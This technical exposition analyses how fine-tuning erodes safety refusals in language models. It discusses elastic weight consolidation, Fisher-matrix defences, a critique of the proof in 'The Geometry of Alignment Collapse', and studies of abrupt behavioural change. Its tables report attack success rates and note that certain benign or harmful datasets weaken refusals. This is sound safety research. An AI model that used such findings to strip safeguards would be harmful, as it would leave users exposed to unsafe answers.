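The classic use of this idea is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. After training on an old task, the method records the parameters θ\* and estimates the diagonal entries Fᵢ of the Fisher matrix on the old task's data. It then trains on the new task with a penalty added to the loss:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

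The penalty is λ times the quadratic approximation to the divergence from the old model, with every off-diagonal entry of F set to zero. For a change of a given size, the penalty on each weight is proportional to Fᵢ, so weights with Fᵢ = 0 can move freely.

The missing off-diagonal entries matter even for small steps. In the earlier classifier with inputs 1 and 3, when w rises by 0.1, the full matrix predicts a divergence of 0.00125 nats if b falls by 0.2 and 0.02125 nats if b rises by 0.2. The diagonal alone gives 0.01125 nats in both cases. EWC also keeps F at its old value throughout fine-tuning, and its penalty greatly underestimates the divergence for behaviours that start out rare, as calculated earlier.

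Alssum, Itani and colleagues tried EWC on a safety problem in *Unforgotten Safety* (2025). They trained LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on harmless data. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. The attack success rate in the table is the share of harmful test requests that drew an unsafe answer.

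| Method | Attack success after mathematics (%) | Mathematics score (%) | Attack success after coding (%) | Coding score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

The elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalty was too weak on mathematics and too strong on coding, where the model lost more than half its score. It did better on classifying film reviews, where attack success fell from 6.2% to 1.6% while accuracy dropped from 95.4% to 92.2%.

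Dark experience replay had an advantage because it mixes stored safety examples into the new training data. Learning without forgetting is a fairer comparison because, like EWC, it uses no safety data during fine-tuning. It penalises changes in the network's last hidden layer on the new task's inputs, so it measures change that has already happened, whereas EWC extrapolates from a matrix measured at the start. That may be why it did so much better than EWC here, but it is also fragile. When harmful examples made up a fifth of the mathematics data, its attack success rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for replay.

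### The inputs behind the matrix

F depends on the inputs used to compute it, so it may not reflect changes in behaviour on other inputs. If we compute the two-parameter classifier's matrix from x = 1 alone, the predicted divergence is zero for any change that raises w and lowers b by the same amount. Raising w by 1 and lowering b by 1 leaves the prediction at x = 1 unchanged at 0.50, but moves the prediction at x = 3 from 0.50 to 0.88.

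Anyone who uses F to protect a behaviour therefore has to choose examples of it. *Act on What You See* (2026) trains a robot navigation model to behave acceptably around people, then teaches it to slow down or stop before collisions. During the second stage, it protects the earlier behaviour with an EWC penalty, averaging F over "safe frames" only. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) uses the leading eigenvectors of F to identify the part of an update that affects alignment, then penalises that part. In both methods, the protection is limited to what the examples used to compute F cover.

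Computing F on inputs from the old task does not guarantee that it predicts forgetting better than a measure that uses no data. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd and to classify pictures of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing. Across many runs, the size of the weight change, weighted by F computed on the clothing images, explained 58% of the variation in forgetting. The spectral norm of the weight change, which uses no data, also explained 58%.

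The best predictor was the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, measured on the *digits*, which explained 96% of the variation. This is odd, because a model can change its old-task predictions without changing its new-task ones, as the two-input classifier shows. The relationship must therefore depend on how networks and tasks interact, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism to explain it. In their language-model experiments, the KL divergence explained only 71%. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 across its own models, methods and datasets, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. The measure also requires the fine-tuned model, so it can't be used to predict anything before training starts.

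### Why harmless fine-tuning might damage safety

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, February 2026) uses F more ambitiously, to study why harmless fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour. It defines a skill, such as refusing harmful requests, by an ideal distribution of responses, and assumes that the original model matches this distribution exactly. The loss of skill then equals the KL divergence from the original model to the fine-tuned one, averaged over the skill's prompts. For a small parameter change d, this divergence is about ½dᵀFd.

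Their starting point is a baseline in which fine-tuning moves the n parameters a distance η in a random direction. The expected loss of skill is then

$$\frac{\eta^2}{2n}\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)$$

where Tr(F) is the sum of the eigenvalues. If the skill depends on 100 directions in a model with a billion parameters, a random update puts about one ten-millionth of its squared length into them. The damage should be negligible. Yet earlier studies found that refusals can drop sharply within a few steps of harmless fine-tuning, so real updates cannot behave like random ones.

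Springer and colleagues propose that three conditions hold together:

1. A small number of F's eigenvectors account for nearly all of its total. They span the sensitive subspace, where movement damages the skill.
2. The initial gradient g of the fine-tuning loss has almost no component in that subspace.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path into it. The strength of this bending, γ, is the length of the sensitive part of ∇g·g, measured with F, where ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss.

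With infinitesimal steps, the displacement after time t (the sum of the learning rates so far) is

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \tfrac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\, g + O(t^3)$$

Condition 2 makes the sensitive part of the first term small. The sensitive part of the second term has length ½γt² under F, and the divergence is half the squared length, which gives γ²t⁴/8. The paper's main claim is that damage to the skill grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

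A two-parameter example shows how the fine-tuning path can bend towards a sensitive parameter. Let a and b start at zero, and let the safety skill depend on a single logit equal to a, so its starting probability is 0.50 and only a is sensitive. Suppose the fine-tuning loss is −b − ab. Its initial gradient has no component along a, so gradient descent first raises b alone. Once b is positive, raising a also lowers the loss, so a begins to rise, at first as ½t², where t is training time. A defence that checked only the initial gradient would not detect this later change in a.

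### Where the proof fails

The mechanism is plausible, but the proof does not establish the fourth-power lower bound on the damage. It derives the bound by subtracting an error term proportional to the cube of the displacement from a t⁴ term. Because the displacement grows in proportion to t, the error term can be as large as a constant times t³. The t⁴ term need not survive this subtraction when t is small, contrary to the proof's conclusion. For example, at t = 0.01, t³ is a hundred times t⁴. The theorem concerns the start of training, when t is small and the problem is worst.

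We can avoid the problem by expanding the logits instead of the divergence. Suppose that moving along g has no first-order effect on the logits for any safety prompt, so that Jg = 0, where J is the Jacobian of the logits. The change in the logits is then

$$\Delta z = \frac{t^2}{2}\left(J\,\nabla g\, g + H_f[g,g]\right) + O(t^3)$$

H_f[g, g] is the second derivative of the logits along g. The divergence is quadratic in Δz to leading order, so it generally grows as t⁴ in this special case. But the coefficient has two parts. The term J∇g·g comes from the bend in the path and is the only part Springer and colleagues count. H_f[g, g] comes from the network's own curvature, which changes the logits even if the path is straight. Both terms are of the same order, and they can add or cancel.

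The table shows the effect on the two-parameter example. In every row, *F* is the same, *a* is the only sensitive parameter, and the initial gradient has no component along *a*.

| Fine-tuning loss | Safety logit | γ | Divergence at t = 0.25 (millionths of a nat) | Divergence at t = 0.5 | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −b − ab | a | 0.5 | 123 | 2,035 | 16.5 |
| −b − ab | a + ½b² | 0.5 | 501 | 8,647 | 17.3 |
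| −b − ab | a − ½b² | 0.5 | 0.03 | 8.3 | 272 |
| −b | a + ½b² | 0 | 122 | 1,952 | 16.0 |

The logit a − ½b² is a counterexample to the theorem as stated, because all three of the paper's conditions hold but the two terms cancel and the divergence grows as t⁸. In the last row, the path is straight and γ is zero, but the divergence still grows as t⁴. Bending is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the divergence to grow as t⁴. The last row is another case of a singular direction along which predictions change only at higher order.

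Real networks are also unlikely to satisfy Jg = 0 exactly. If the initial gradient has any first-order effect on the safety prompts, the divergence starts with a term ½t²gᵀFg, which is larger than any t⁴ term when t is small enough. The paper's conditions allow a small first-order effect, so damage could begin as t² and perhaps steepen later.

In an appendix, Springer and colleagues allow the sensitive subspace to rotate as F changes. Their bound then becomes (½γ − ρ)t², where ρ measures the rotation. The correction has the same order as the main term, although they say that rotation adds only constant factors and lower-order corrections. The bound is useless unless γ is more than twice ρ, but they require only that γ exceed ρ.

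The choice of optimiser also matters. Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or a close relative, which rescales each parameter's step. Adam's first step has the same size for every parameter with a non-zero gradient. A gradient of (1, −2) is orthogonal to the direction (2, 1), but the resulting step is proportional to (1, −1), which has a component along (2, 1). An update can therefore have a component in the sensitive subspace from the first step, without any bending.

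### The experiments on two models

Springer and colleagues first checked whether F has a few dominant eigenvalues. They took gradients on 100 safe responses, used a random projection to compress each weight matrix's gradient to 4,096 numbers, and built F from the results. The eigenvalues fell off steeply, as condition 1 requires. But if each response supplied one gradient, F could have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096 for any model, so only the decline within those 100 would be evidence. F is an empirical Fisher because the responses came from a dataset.

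They then fine-tuned two models on seven datasets, both with LoRA and by training all the weights. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, all weights | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
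| Alpaca instructions, random | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper concludes that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but in its own figures LLaMA with LoRA scored 1.10 for harmfulness after training on either summaries or mathematics, slightly below its starting score.

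To link the damage to F, Springer and colleagues computed an overlap score for each module, dᵀFd, where d is the module's total weight change from fine-tuning and F is measured beforehand. Apart from the random projection, this score is twice the predicted divergence. When they trained all the weights, the two bad-advice datasets had overlap patterns similar to the openly harmful one, and the ordinary datasets scored much lower.

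The exception is Alpaca Top 100, a set of ordinary instructions known to weaken safety. It raised harmfulness to about 3.7 in both models, but its overlap was hard to tell apart from that of the ordinary datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that the reason is noise from the random projection or the variety of the instructions. This is awkward for the theory because the dataset is the closest match to the puzzle it is meant to explain. Bad medical advice is already harmful in content, so hidden geometry isn't needed to explain why training on it might weaken safety. School mathematics also fits poorly on Qwen, where it raised harmfulness to 3.42 even though the paper groups it with the low-overlap datasets.

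With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness in either model. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA introduces new dominant directions into the weights, which makes F from the original model less relevant, or that the bend in the path matters more under LoRA's constraints. They did not test either explanation.

The experiments record harmfulness only at the end of training and never estimate the exponent γ. The overlap score requires the finished weight change, so it can rank models before safety testing but not before training. The score also rises with the overall size of the update, a simpler measure that the paper does not compare it with. That comparison would be worth making because the Fisher-weighted change and the spectral norm tied in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiment.

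A direct test looks feasible. One could fine-tune with plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate, save the model after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps, and measure the divergence on a fixed set of safety prompts. Fourfold growth in the divergence with each doubling of steps would indicate a first-order effect, and sixteenfold growth would support the fourth power. Springer and colleagues say the second-order calculation requires too much computation to be practical, but ∇g·g for one gradient is a single Hessian-vector product, which takes only a few times as long to compute as the gradient.

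### How quickly a measured matrix goes out of date

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give some evidence on the fixed-matrix assumption in reinforcement learning. For each mathematics prompt, they estimated the diagonal of F from sampled answers and compared the sum of its entries with the variance of the reward, which is p(1 − p) if the model answers correctly with probability p. In the one-logit model, the two are identical.

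The correlation between a prompt's sensitivity, measured by the trace of F, and its reward variance was 0.41 when both were measured at the same checkpoint, but close to zero when they were measured at different checkpoints. Sensitivity earlier in training therefore did not predict which prompts had a high reward variance later. Part of this drop may be due to changes in the reward variance rather than in F, since both change as the model learns a prompt. Two correlations also don't show how quickly the association fades, and the trace is a crude summary of a matrix.

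Mahdavinia, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Optimization Dynamics for Curvature-Informed Model Merging*, found more stability when they fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B separately on mathematics, coding, instruction following and other skills. They approximated the diagonal of F with the running averages of squared gradients that Adam already keeps. The patterns in these averages were very similar across the copies, and the researchers offer this as a reason why simply averaging the weights of such models often works.

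The two findings are compatible. A weight can stay among the most sensitive in the network while the prompts that make it sensitive change. But a similar diagonal does not guarantee that the sensitive directions are the same. The matrices

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.9\\ -0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

have the same diagonal. In one, raising both weights together changes the predictions nineteen times as much as moving them in opposite directions, and in the other it is the reverse. A defence that steers updates away from sensitive directions needs the off-diagonal entries, and Mahdavinia and colleagues' comparison doesn't include them.

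### Abrupt changes in behaviour

Some studies report that behaviour changes suddenly during fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues argue that fourth-power growth explains this, since a smooth t⁴ curve stays low and then climbs steeply. But a sudden change is weak evidence for fourth-power growth, because a linear rise in a logit can produce one too. If the logit of an unwanted answer starts at −6 and rises by 1 per step, the answer's probability is only 5% after three steps but 73% after seven.

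Scoring can make a change look even more abrupt. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a pass-or-fail score can jump while the underlying quantity changes in arbitrarily small steps. A related effect occurs when an answer counts as correct only if all its parts are correct. With 20 independent parts, raising the reliability of each from 80% to 95% increases the share of fully correct answers from about 1% to 36%.

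Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, reports sharp transitions in direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another. The study varied β, a setting that controls the strength of the preference term, and trained a fresh copy of the model at each value. It therefore compares finished models and does not show a sudden change during a run. In Mistral-7B, the score on three logic questions was positive only at β = 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. The score is a difference in log-probability per token, so we can see how far the outputs moved:

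| β | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic score | −0.23 | +0.16 | −0.06 | +0.04 | +0.15 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

Most of these values are close to zero, so the abrupt changes are mainly in sign. Five repeats at β = 0.006 had a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is enough to flip the sign of most of the values. The score for following output formats changed much more, from +4.44 to −0.62 when β doubled from 0.0005 to 0.001. That is a large difference in the output distribution, though it comes from one run at each setting. Qwen-1.5-7B showed only smooth changes.

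Pollanen also cites path dependence as evidence that the transitions are not a scoring artefact. Models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.010 averaged +0.29 on logic, while models that first spent 200 steps at β = 0.020 averaged −0.12. But the second group trained for twice as long, and no comparison group trained for 400 steps at β = 0.010, so the extra training could account for the difference.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses continuous measures of the models' output instead of pass-or-fail scores. Several of these measures, including a KL divergence, turned sharply while the training loss stayed smooth. They describe the output distribution more directly, but the study appears to concern training from scratch, not fine-tuning.

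The clearest example during fine-tuning is in Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026), *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They trained five language models on ten sentences in which the correct word has a close rival, such as "shame" and "guilt". After each gradient step, they computed a score from the probabilities of all likely words. Each word's probability was weighted by how much closer its embedding (the vector that represents it) is to the correct word's embedding than to the rival's. For several sentences, nearly all of the change in this score happened in a single step.

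Prakash and Dontabhaktuni first considered whether the embeddings were reorganising. The jumps remained when they repeated the training with LoRA, which left the embeddings unchanged, so they place the jump in the softmax. With fixed embeddings, the score is a weighted sum of probabilities with constant weights, so a large jump in the score reflects a real change in the output distribution from one step to the next, not an effect of a threshold.

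A word's probability can jump from 0.50 to 0.95 in one step without any discontinuity in the model, but its log-odds must rise by 2.9, which is a large change for a single update. At a learning rate small enough to move the log-odds by 0.1 per step, the same change would take about 29 steps, and the quadratic formula, recomputed at each step, could follow it closely. Applied once from the starting point, the formula would give a divergence of 1.08 nats for the whole change, compared with the true value of 0.83.
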